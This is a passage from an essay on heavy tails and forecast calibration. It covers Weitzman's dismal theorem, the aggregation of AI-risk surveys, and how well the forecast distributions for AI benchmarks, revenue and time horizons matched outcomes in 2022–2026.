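The third source of heavy tails is uncertainty about a distribution's spread, which thickens the tails just as mixing lognormals does in the mixtures suggested for AGI dates. Weitzman's best-known result relies on this effect.

### The dismal theorem

Weitzman's dismal theorem is about how much a society should give up now to protect itself against a later catastrophe. Climate change is his main example, but he lists "runaway computer systems" among other possible catastrophes of comparable size.

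Let C be future consumption, with today's level set at 1. Weitzman makes the usual assumption that an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much to a society whose consumption has halved. Today's value of a guaranteed extra unit in the future is then the average of C^(−η) over all possible futures, multiplied by a discount factor.

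Let Y = ln C. If Y is normal with a known mean m and standard deviation s, then C^(−η) is lognormal with the finite average e^(−ηm + η²s²/2). But suppose society has to estimate s from a limited number of observations, starting from a prior density proportional to a power of 1/s, similar to Jaynes's density for an unknown scale. The forecast for Y is then a Student t distribution instead of a normal. As Y falls, its density shrinks only as a power of |Y|, while C^(−η), the value of an extra unit, grows exponentially. The average of C^(−η) is therefore infinite.

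More data makes the tail thinner, but never thin enough to make the average finite. Discounting doesn't make it finite either, because it only multiplies an infinite number by a constant. Weitzman concludes that uncertainty about catastrophes can matter more than the choice of discount rate, which economists had long been debating.

The infinity can come from very unlikely outcomes. With 10 degrees of freedom, a scale of 0.1, a median of no growth and η = 2, the probability falls faster than the stakes rise until consumption has dropped by more than 99%. The stakes rise faster only beyond that point. No society has data on such outcomes, and it isn't obvious that the formula C^(−η) would still describe what people care about there.

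Weitzman avoids a literal infinity by setting a minimum level of consumption, which represents the death of a person or the end of civilisation. He ties this minimum to a number λ, the rate at which people would trade consumption for a lower risk of that outcome. For an individual's life, he puts λ at roughly 100, meaning that someone would give up 1% of a year's consumption to avoid a 0.01% risk of death. For civilisation, λ is presumably much higher, but nobody knows how much. Under the theorem, the value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption grows without limit as λ grows, whatever the amount of data.

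In his example, with λ = 1,000, η = 2 and a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, society should be willing to pay 83% of its consumption to avoid the catastrophe. For η = 2, his formulas for this share simplify to qλ/(1 + qλ), where q is the probability of the catastrophe.

| Probability of catastrophe | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 | λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5% | 33% | 83% |
| 0.5% | 33% | 83% | 98% |

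Only the product of q and λ matters, so a tenfold error in λ, the value placed on avoiding an AI catastrophe, has the same effect as a tenfold error in q, its probability. Forecasters argue at length about q, but λ may be just as uncertain.

### What a bound on losses changes

Real losses have limits. An accident can't kill more people than are alive or destroy more wealth than exists, so the true mean must be finite, but it may still depend heavily on where the limit is. The table shows the means, in billions of dollars, of four loss forecasts under different caps. Each forecast has a median of $10 billion, and any loss above the cap counts as equal to it. A cap of $100 trillion is roughly one year of world output.

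| Forecast | Cap of $1 trillion | $10 trillion | $100 trillion | $1,000 trillion | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, γ = 1.5 | 18 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Power law, γ = 1 | 31 | 43 | 55 | 66 | infinite |
| Wide lognormal | 112 | 254 | 397 | 476 | 504 |
| Power law, γ = 0.5 | 98 | 314 | 998 | 3,160 | infinite |

The cap hardly affects the mean when γ = 1.5, but when γ = 0.5, each tenfold increase in the cap roughly triples the mean, so the result depends largely on the analyst's choice of cap. The other two rows show that an infinite mean is a poor guide to practical importance. The power law with γ = 1 has an infinite mean without a cap, but under every cap in the table its mean is far below that of the lognormal. The cap would have to be around 10^44 billion dollars for the two means to be equal.

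In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, the economist William Nordhaus (2010) proposes a test for whether extreme events rule out a best policy. Suppose a city plans for earthquakes with at least a 1% chance each year and bans building within 100 metres of a fault. It should repeat the analysis with cut-offs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the safe distance levels off, the tail may matter but the city can still choose a policy. If the distance keeps growing, no policy is best, which Nordhaus calls strong tail dominance. Anyone who simulates losses from AI can run the same check by moving the cap.

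Nordhaus also argues that the dismal theorem needs stronger assumptions than heavy tails alone. If 1/C, where C is consumption, follows a power law with exponent γ, expected utility is finite as long as γ exceeds η − 1. For example, it is finite when η = 2.5 and γ = 2.5, but not when η = 3.5 and γ = 2. Weitzman gets an infinite result for any positive η because he puts the power law on the logarithm of consumption, which gives 1/C a heavier tail than any power law. In two databases of past economic disasters, Nordhaus found tails too thin to trigger the theorem, though such databases can't include a disaster that no one survived to record.

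Nordhaus also objects to the utility function. When η is above 1, utility falls to negative infinity as consumption approaches zero. If an asteroid might destroy all consumption and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion, the function implies that society should pay however small the probability is, even one in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus thinks it more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely so.

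Millner sorts the replies to Weitzman and finds this one the most convincing. He is less persuaded by the argument that only the first small transfer to the future has infinite value. On that view, once society has safely stored some consumption, future consumption can't fall below the stored amount, so further saving has a finite value. Millner answers that no store is certain to survive a climate catastrophe. A fund set aside for the aftermath of an AI catastrophe would have the same weakness.

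He also isn't persuaded by the argument that temperature is limited. In a simple model he examines, warming by any given date has a maximum even if the eventual warming has none, but that maximum doesn't by itself limit the harm. Standard damage formulas imply that some consumption would remain even if the average temperature reached the boiling point of blood. If consumption instead reaches zero at some high but attainable temperature, the theorem applies again. Similarly, a benchmark's maximum score of 100% doesn't limit the harm that a system with that score could do.

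Evidence on the tails is mixed. Anthoff and Tol (2021) estimated tail exponents for the social cost of carbon, the damage done by one extra tonne of carbon dioxide. Two of the three economic models they examined did not support the dismal theorem, and the third supported it at low discount rates. Previously published estimates could not rule it out, and the abstract of the published version, *Testing the dismal theorem*, describes this as "qualified support". These tests use model outputs, so they can't detect a catastrophe that the models leave out.

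If the answer depends on the bound, someone has to decide how bad the worst outcome is, and Millner argues that this is an ethical question as well as an empirical one. Averaging people's preferences doesn't necessarily settle it. He shows that a society's valuation can be unlimited even if every individual's is limited, because the most risk-averse people can dominate the total. An AI forecast that gives the expected loss under several bounds, along with the probability of reaching each one, is more informative than one that gives a single mean.

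### Uncertainty about a probability

A forecaster may also be unsure of the probability p of a catastrophe, and describe that doubt with a density over p. Only the mean of this density matters for one decision about one event. Someone who is certain that the risk is 10% should therefore pay the same for insurance as someone who thinks it is equally likely to be 1% or 19%.

They should disagree about almost everything else. Suppose the risk applies every year, and that the years are independent once p is known.

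| | Known risk of 10% | Either 1% or 19% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an event in the coming year | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of at least one event in ten years | 65% | 49% |
| Chance of three or more events in ten years | 7% | 15% |
| Risk in year 11 after ten years without an event | 10% | 3.1% |

Uncertainty about p makes both a clean record and a very bad one more likely. It also makes the record informative, because ten years without an event are much more probable if the risk is 1% than if it is 19%. The third row doesn't apply to a catastrophe that can happen only once, but the chance of getting through the decade is still 51% instead of 35%.

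Events within a year can be linked in the same way. Suppose an insurer covers 100 firms that use the same AI model, and each firm has the same unknown chance of a claim. If that chance is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, the insurer expects 10 claims, just as it would if the chance were known to be 10%. But the standard deviation is 9.4 claims instead of 3, because any error in the estimated risk applies to all 100 firms.

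Uncertainty about a risk can also make research valuable. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million and prevents a $100 million loss. If the risk is known to be 10%, the safeguard is worth buying and further study of the risk is worth nothing. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, a study could show which is correct. The buyer could then skip the safeguard in the low-risk case and accept an expected loss of $1 million. This would reduce the average cost from $5 million to $3 million, so the study is worth up to $2 million.

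A 10% risk can be split into equal chances of 9.9% and 10.1%, equal chances of 1% and 19%, or a 10% chance of 99.1% and a 90% chance of 0.1%. All three can fit the same event, depending on which facts the forecaster treats as unknown. A distribution over a probability is therefore useful for planning only if the forecaster also names the facts that separate the high-risk cases from the low-risk ones, such as whether people could contain a misbehaving AI system.

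### An estimate that fell from 18.7% to 1.6%

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a 2022 contest essay by Bates, applied a distribution of this kind to the risk that an out-of-control AI permanently disempowers humanity. Its model has six steps, all of which must happen for the catastrophe to occur. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, who each gave a probability for every step, assuming the earlier steps had happened. Multiplying the group's average answers gave an overall risk of 18.7%.

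Bates argued that this figure does not reflect how widely the answers vary. For each of 5,000 simulated forecasts, he picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six answers. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. His headline figure was 1.6%, the geometric mean of odds across the simulated forecasts.

The low results come from multiplying the answers. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves the product unchanged. One low answer is therefore enough to make the product low, however high the others are.

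This skew doesn't lower the average risk, though. When the answers are drawn independently, the arithmetic mean of the products equals the product of the arithmetic means, no matter how widely the answers vary. The arithmetic mean of the simulated forecasts was 9.65%, and multiplying the arithmetic means of the six steps gave 9.74%. The small gap is probably due to missing answers. The original 18.7% was higher because Bates had used the geometric mean of odds for each step. Both the fall from 18.7% to 9.65% and the further fall to 1.6% therefore depend on where he used each kind of average.

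The arithmetic mean is the right average for a bet or a budget if the simulated results represent worlds we might be in. For example, if a risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, the chance of the event is 25%, but the geometric mean of odds gives 9%. Bates's results contain a similar conflict, because a 5% chance of a risk of at least 50% implies an overall risk of at least 2.5%. The geometric mean is easier to justify for pooling several people's forecasts of the same event, and its defenders cite tests in which it predicted better than the arithmetic mean. But most of the simulated forecasts combine answers from several people, so they may not match any one person's view.

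Mixing different people's answers at random can also give a lower mean than averaging their overall forecasts. Suppose one person gives 10% for each of six steps and another gives 99%. Their overall forecasts are one in a million and 94%, and the average is 47%. Drawing each step separately from either person gives a mean of only 2.6%, because a draw rarely takes all six answers from the pessimist. Murray and colleagues avoided this in their cybercrime simulation by taking every factor in a run from the same expert. Bates compared the two methods on his own survey when a reader asked.

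| Source of the six answers | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| A random respondent for each step | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| The same respondent for all steps | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Bates considered the difference too small to undermine an argument about orders of magnitude. That is fair for the geometric mean, but keeping each person's answers together nearly doubles the arithmetic mean and brings it close to the original 18.7%.

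Switching to the geometric mean did not remove the dependence on extreme answers, because it is also sensitive to very low ones. Removing the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question raised it from 1.6% to about 7%. Bates had already replaced answers of 0% with 1%, because a single zero would make the geometric mean zero.

A deeper objection is that the six-step model has only one route to catastrophe. If survival instead required six safeguards to all hold, the same procedure would produce many simulated worlds with a low chance of survival. Bates accepts that the structure of the model needs its own analysis. His recommendation to find out whether the risk is high or low holds up better. He especially recommends studying whether people could contain a misaligned system, the step on which experts and non-experts in his survey differed most.

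Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, makes a related point about a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in which several layers protect humanity from catastrophe. He argues that for someone with no reason to favour any particular estimate, the relationships between the layers make the risk higher than it first appears. For example, suppose there are four layers, and each layer's chance of failure is uniformly distributed between 0 and 100%. If the four chances are independent, the probability that every layer fails is (1/2)⁴, or about 6%. If all four layers share one unknown chance of failure p, that probability is the mean of p⁴, which is 20%.

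## Whether forecast distributions have been wide enough

Many forecasts of AI test scores and revenue can now be compared with the actual results, though nobody can check a forecast of human extinction against a track record. A median close to the outcome is weak evidence of a good distribution. Judging the whole distribution takes other measures, because a forecaster can get the median nearly right by luck, or miss by a lot after giving fair warning with a wide interval.

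### Judging a density after the event

Coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside intervals of a stated probability, is the simplest measure, but it is reliable only with many outcomes. With ten outcomes, a forecaster whose 90% intervals have a true coverage rate of 90% has a 74% chance of getting at least nine inside, and one whose true rate is only 80% still has a 38% chance. Useless forecasts can also have perfect coverage, since a forecaster can reach exactly 90% by giving nine absurdly wide intervals and one that cannot contain the outcome.

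The outcome's position in the forecast CDF is more informative. For an outcome y, this position is F(y), the probability the forecaster gave to that value or a lower one. Over many questions, a well-calibrated forecaster's outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The distributions were too narrow if outcomes cluster at both ends, and too wide if they cluster around 50%. A cluster only near 100% suggests that the medians were consistently too low, and one only near 0% suggests that they were too high.

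Scoring rules combine accuracy and width in one number. Four are common for continuous forecasts.

- The log score is ln f(y), the logarithm of the density at the outcome. Higher is better.
- The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx, where 1[x ≥ y] is 1 for values at or above the outcome and 0 below it. It measures the gap between the forecast CDF and the single step that a perfect forecast would have drawn. For a forecast that puts all its probability on one value, it equals the absolute error. Lower is better.
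- The pinball loss judges one quantile. If q is the stated quantile for probability p, the loss is p(y − q) when the outcome is above q and (1 − p)(q − y) when it is below. Averaging this loss over all values of p and doubling it gives the CRPS.
- The interval score is the width of an interval plus a penalty of 2/α times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, where 1 − α is the interval's stated probability. For a 90% interval, each point outside costs as much as 20 points of width.

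All four rules give forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. The table applies the rules to two normally distributed forecasts of a test score. Both have a median of 60%, but the narrow one has a standard deviation of 5 points and the wide one 15.

| Measure | Narrow, outcome 63% | Wide, outcome 63% | Narrow, outcome 90% | Wide, outcome 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
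| Inside the 90% interval | yes | yes | no | no |
| Position in the forecast CDF | 73% | 58% | above 99.9999% | 97.7% |
| Log score | −2.7 | −3.6 | −20.5 | −5.6 |
| CRPS, in points | 1.9 | 3.7 | 27.2 | 21.8 |
| Pinball loss at the 90% quantile | 0.3 | 1.6 | 21.2 | 9.7 |
| Interval score at 90% | 16 | 49 | 452 | 156 |

Coverage doesn't distinguish the two forecasters. Under every other rule, the narrow forecaster does better when the outcome is close and worse when it is far away, but how much worse depends on the rule. The narrow forecaster needs about 16 close outcomes to make up for one distant outcome under the log score, but only three under the CRPS.

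The log score depends on the probability density at the outcome, so when a survey has collected only quartiles, the score depends partly on the curve an analyst drew through them. The pinball loss at those quartiles uses only the respondent's reported values and the outcome. However, a low pinball loss can come from good medians as well as well-chosen widths. *TinyCast* (2026), which presents a small AI model for forecasting time series, therefore also reports coverage and an interval score.

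### The 2021 benchmark contest

In August 2021 a machine-learning research group at Berkeley opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. Forecasters gave distributions for the best score any AI would have reached on four tests by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each test had a prize pool of $5,000. The tests were MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level; a test of recognising images altered to fool the model; and a test of recognising actions in videos.

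The combined forecasts for June 2022 were 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. The actual results were 50.3% and about 68%, both far out in the upper tails of the forecast distributions. The result for videos was somewhat above the forecast of 73.0%, and the result for altered images was somewhat below the forecast of 70.4%, but both had reasonable density under their forecast distributions.

A well-calibrated forecaster would miss at least two out of four independent 90% intervals about 5% of the time, so the number of misses alone proves little. The size of the MATH miss is harder to attribute to chance. Forecasters expected the best score to rise 5.8 points from 6.9%, where it stood when the contest opened, but it rose 7.5 times as much. They had expected scores to pass 50% by 2025, but scores reached roughly that level three years earlier.

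Some of this was bad luck. The 50.3% result came from Google's Minerva model, and Google published it on the day the question closed. If it had appeared a day later, the 2022 forecast would have looked much better. But forecasters could have found a precedent for such a jump. On LAMBADA, an older language test, the best score rose from 7.3% in the original paper to 49% within a year. When a test is new and few people have tried to do well on it, a forecast of next year's score should have a long upper tail.

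AI researchers would probably have done no better. The contest's organiser had publicly called the MATH forecasts surprisingly high, and at least one person had told his group that the test was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

### How much the interface explains

Hypermind's interface limited the standard deviation that a forecaster could enter on some questions, so the software may have caused some of the narrowness. A wider symmetrical curve could have covered the MMLU result, but the MATH forecast needed a higher centre or a lopsided shape. On MMLU, a normal distribution centred on 57.1% needs a standard deviation of only 6.6 points to put the actual score of 68% at its 95% quantile. On MATH, a normal distribution centred on 12.7% needs 22.9 points to do the same for the actual score of 50.3%, and it would then give a 29% chance of a score below zero.

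Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote the AI 2027 timelines forecast, had entered the contest and estimated how the interface had affected his forecasts. While forecasting MMLU, he had written in his notes, "Why is the max SD so low???" He thought there was a 40% chance that without the limit on standard deviation, his 90% interval would have included the MMLU result. On MATH, he hadn't used the largest standard deviation allowed. He would have given high scores more weight if he could have entered a mixture, but he was 90% sure that the result, 50.3%, would still have been above his 95% quantile. By these estimates, a better interface would have reduced his expected number of misses on the two tests from 2 to 1.5.

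A forecast made with software that accepted any distribution supports the same reading. The organiser paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast the best MATH score in 2026. The 2022 result was already at about the 75% quantile of the group's 2026 distribution, so it would presumably have been much further into the tail of a distribution for 2022. The cap therefore explains part of the MMLU miss but very little of the MATH miss.

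### The second year

Forecasts for June 2023 were better. The organiser published his own in July 2022, and the results fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The crowd forecast on Metaculus was similar and slightly more accurate. The best qualifying score on MATH was 69.6%. Hypermind's forecast for MATH was narrower than the other two and still included that result, but the MMLU result again fell far outside Hypermind's distribution.

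One cause of that second MMLU miss was a low median, which is a separate problem from width. Hypermind's median for 2023 was 72.5%, but the organiser estimated that combining two already published methods would have given 74.2%. One participant recalled that the interface still limited the width of forecasts, and suspected that it also pulled uninformed forecasters downwards by displaying current scores. The same participant wondered whether some forecasts were left over from the previous year.

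The organiser had also published his reasoning, so he could check it as well as the final numbers. He had listed most of the ways in which MATH scores might rise, but had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. He had overlooked the chance that the next model to set a record would be worse than the last in some respects, such as how much mathematical text it had trained on. He concluded that a forecast should allow for causes the forecaster has not listed.

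Two results near the middle of their forecast distributions don't show that the widths were right. If the organiser's curves were roughly normal and he had doubled their standard deviations, the results would have fallen at about the 45th and 58th percentiles instead of the 41st and 66th, which would look just as good. His score would have been worse, but it takes many outcomes to show that a forecaster's distributions are consistently too wide.

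### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

This tournament took place in 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes were known. Four of these concerned AI progress, and the table gives the probabilities that each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

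| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A continuous forecast gives zero probability to any exact score, so the first three rows presumably show the chance of a score at least as high as the one achieved. An analyst can read this chance from a CDF drawn through a forecaster's quantiles. For MATH in 2024, the AI experts' median was about 80% and their 95% quantile was 95%. A straight line between those two points and a normal curve on the log-odds scale both give a 20% chance of a score of 90% or more. The choice of curve matters again beyond the last quantile, where a straight line to a score of 100% gives a 2% chance of a score above 98%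 and the log-odds curve gives 0.4%.

How bad these averages are depends on whether the four outcomes were independent. If they were, a well-calibrated forecaster would have about a 0.1% chance of an average as low as the superforecasters' and about a 4% chance of one as low as the experts'. If one shared cause moved all four together, they would count as a single observation, and the chances would be roughly 10% and 25%. The true chances are somewhere in between, because the same advances in language models raised all four results.

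On MATH and MMLU, the experts' medians were higher than the superforecasters', but their distributions were narrower, measured from the median to the 95% quantile. The higher medians still put the experts' 95% quantile for MMLU above the superforecasters'. By August 2023, Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the 2024 MMLU result would exceed the superforecasters' 95% quantile and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'. The superforecasters' forecasts had been even lower in the tournament's initial stage, when their 95% quantile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above the score that Minerva reached at about that time.

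The same people made the opposite error on climate technology, where they overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Predicting faster progress for every technology would therefore have improved the AI forecasts but made these two worse.

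Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still no sign that it beat the trend algorithm. Accuracy on these questions did not correlate with participants' estimates of existential risk, so we cannot yet use short-term accuracy to decide whose forecasts of the far tail to trust.

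### Intervals that could not all be right

Carlini's survey of his readers shows that analysts can sometimes tell that a group's intervals are too narrow before the outcome is known. The group's coverage can be no higher than the largest share of intervals that contain any single possible outcome. Carlini asked for 90% intervals on the percentage of contestants that the best off-the-shelf AI system would beat in a programming contest. The answers were so scattered and so narrow that at most half of them could be right, although anyone could have answered 0 to 100.

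One question of this kind is compatible with good calibration if coverage on the others is high enough. If coverage is at most 50% on one of 30 questions, the other 29 must average at least 91.4% for overall coverage to reach 90%. But Carlini found overconfidence on all of his questions. Some respondents were 90% sure that the most valuable AI company would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion, while another gave a range from $2 billion to $20 trillion. Carlini's test cannot rule out overconfidence, since intervals that all overlap can still all miss the outcome.

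Participants in the 2025 AI Digest survey did much better. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 people, most of whom were early in their careers and expected rapid progress. Respondents could add 80% credible intervals to their forecasts for the end of 2025, and on each question, between a third and two-fifths of those who answered gave valid intervals.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
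|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

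Of the 906 intervals, 702 (77.5%) contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. On the five benchmarks alone, 81.4% did. Epoch AI later raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, so the coverage on that benchmark may be based on the older result. The people who chose to give intervals may have been more careful than the rest, but the survey is good evidence that forecasters of AI don't always give intervals that are too narrow.

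Forecasts with an accurate median were not always wide enough. The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, yet fewer intervals contained the outcome there than on SWE-bench Verified, where the median was seven points too high. The FrontierMath median was also the result of two errors that partly cancelled. It was around 30% below the eventual result before OpenAI announced o3, which raised the record from 2% to about 25%, and around 10% above it afterwards. Forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) overestimated the result by more. At one point their median was 65.7%, with quartiles of 52% and 78.5%. A normal curve with about the same quartiles puts the outcome near its 10th percentile. The latest Metaculus estimate was 42.4%, but its accuracy is less impressive because more of the year had passed.

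Revenue was the worst miss, because of two errors of similar size. The survey gave respondents a combined figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. The true figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implies growth by a factor of 3.4 from the outdated figure. The same growth from the correct figure would have led to about $22 billion. The rest of the miss came from underestimating growth, since revenue actually grew by a factor of 4.8. An interval that reflected only uncertainty about growth would not have accounted for the error in the starting figure.

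Other forecasts from these years were too high. On the Metaculus question *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (elifland, 2022), the crowd predicted 80.6% for a harder part of the QuALITY reading test, and the result was 69.7%. Participants in the persuasion tournament, by contrast, had underestimated progress on another version of the test. Progress was also mostly slower than in AI 2027's scenario, though AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* found that OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly above the scenario's figure, at about $20 billion against $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve AI Futures Project had originally published, which contained an error.

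### Forecasts that 2026 overtook

Experts on the LEAP panel have so far mostly forecast slower progress than has occurred. In the panel's 2025 surveys, Murphy and colleagues found that the median expert expected a best FrontierMath score of 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of experts had a median forecast of 90% or more for 2030. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score had reached 94% by September 2026.

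Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, predicted 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, more than most panellists expected. Errors in the original FrontierMath problems may explain part of the miss, since Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of them in 2026. But even if all of those had been impossible to pass, and models had solved 94% of the rest, the score would have been about 55%, well above his 32% forecast for the end of 2026.

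LEAP's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems, was out of date even sooner. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The survey closed on 20 December 2025, and soon afterwards the institute reported that GPT-5.2 had scored 33%. A reader pointed out that the test then had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. A forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems on this test, and a score of five has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Sampling error of that size should have widened the panel's distributions, whatever its members thought about progress.

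In a survey in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public to forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts' median implied a doubling about every seven months. METR's earlier estimate of one doubling every 165 days would have given about 4.4 hours, so the median expert expected growth to slow. Todd's forecast was better, with a median of 6 hours and a range of about 5 to 9.

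Cotra's forecast of the 50% time horizon shows the risk of judging a forecast early. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), she judged by early March that her January forecast was clearly too conservative. But METR's figure for November was up to 27 hours, close to her median of 24 hours and at the 58th percentile of the lognormal fitted to her answers earlier. METR had moved to a new, harder set of tasks by then, so the two assessments don't measure quite the same thing.

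Scoring a forecast before its date has arrived also introduces a bias. A forecast of the best score so far is shown to be too low as soon as a score passes it, but nobody can tell that it was too high until the deadline. A review in autumn 2026 of forecasts for the end of the year was therefore bound to find more that were clearly too low than clearly too high. Todd's own revenue forecast, a median of $225 billion for the end of 2026, may turn out too high, although he expects the result to fall within his interval. This bias can't explain the miss on FrontierMath, where the score had passed the median expert's forecast for 2030 more than four years early.

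Mathematical discovery surprised forecasters just as much. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of those problems, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. At a constant hazard rate, this implies about a 7% chance by September 2026, when AI seems to have solved one, according to Todd. Todd had given a 7% chance by December 2027.

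Todd counts three panel forecasts where the outcome fell inside his interval and two where it fell far outside, both times because he expected slower progress. If he means the range between the quartiles LEAP asks for, a well-calibrated forecaster would expect about half of outcomes to fall outside it. Two misses in five would then be unremarkable, and only their size and shared direction suggest a problem.

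Todd explains that in early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or slow to its earlier pace, and he often put his forecast halfway between. That belief is a mixture distribution with two peaks, one for each scenario. His median might have been defensible, but a narrow distribution around it would have left out both scenarios.

### Intervals written by AI models

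Tests of AI models as forecasters can use far more questions. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions drawn from news articles, such as the size of the 2025 silver shortage. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, and the models could search about 320,000 articles from earlier in 2025.

No model reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest, at 61.5%. With 1,000 independent questions, the standard error for Gemini 3.1 Pro is 1.3 points, so its shortfall is far too large to be due to chance. If each model's errors were normal and centred on zero, Gemini 3.1 Pro's intervals would have to be about 1.3 times as wide to reach 90% coverage, and DeepSeek v3.2's about 1.9 times as wide.

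Qin and Andriushchenko calculated the interval score on a logarithmic scale so that questions with answers in the millions wouldn't dominate the results. The score distinguished between models with similar coverage. GPT-5.1's intervals covered 74.6% of outcomes, slightly fewer than GPT-5.4's, but scored clearly better because they were better placed. Sonnet 4.5's intervals were wide and still covered only 68.0%, so widening them further would have been a poor solution.

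The models gave wider intervals where their estimates were less accurate, but not wide enough for large numbers. Most models' intervals covered over 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but under 65% of answers above 100,000. Coverage also fell from about 86% when a model used one round of searching to 65% when it used five. Qin and Andriushchenko think this is because models search for longer on harder questions. If so, the models responded to difficulty by searching for longer but didn't widen their intervals enough.

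*TinyCast* shows how a forecasting method can itself make intervals too narrow. Its model predicts a series in blocks and calculates each block as though the medians of the earlier ones had come true, so the intervals don't widen enough as uncertainty accumulates. If four blocks each add an independent error of the same size, the interval after the fourth should be twice as wide as after the first. If it stayed at its original width, a stated 90% interval would cover only 59% of outcomes. Someone who forecasts 2028 by assuming their best guess for 2027 is correct makes the same mistake.

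Later systems forecast better than the models in these tests. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots with ten professional forecasters from Metaculus. The professionals' lead was 0.26 points per question, down from 20 in the second quarter of 2025, and was not statistically significant. These scores don't measure how often the bots' intervals contain the outcome, so we can't tell from them whether the models' overconfidence about quantities has also shrunk.

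### Centre, width and tail shape

When an outcome lands far from a forecast, the forecast distribution may have had the wrong centre, too little width, or tails that were too thin. Each error has a different remedy, but a single outcome gives little evidence of which error occurred. Suppose someone had forecast the 2022 MMLU score with a normal distribution centred on 57% and a standard deviation of 4 points, which gives a 0.3% chance of a score of 68% or more. The table shows three changes to this forecast, each of which raises that chance to about 4%.

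| Forecast | Density at 68%, per point | Chance of 80% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Original normal | 0.002 | practically 0 |
| Centre raised to 61% | 0.022 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Standard deviation raised to 6.3 points | 0.014 | 1 in 8,000 |
| Student t with 2 degrees of freedom and the original quartiles | 0.006 | 1 in 100 |

A score of 68% is strong evidence against the original forecast, because all three revised forecasts give that score a higher density. But it favours the best-fitting revision over the worst by a factor of only 3.4, while the probabilities those two give to the next extreme score differ by a factor of 10,000. A forecaster who already had any reason to expect occasional jumps could reasonably keep the heavy-tailed curve, although it fits this result worst of the three.

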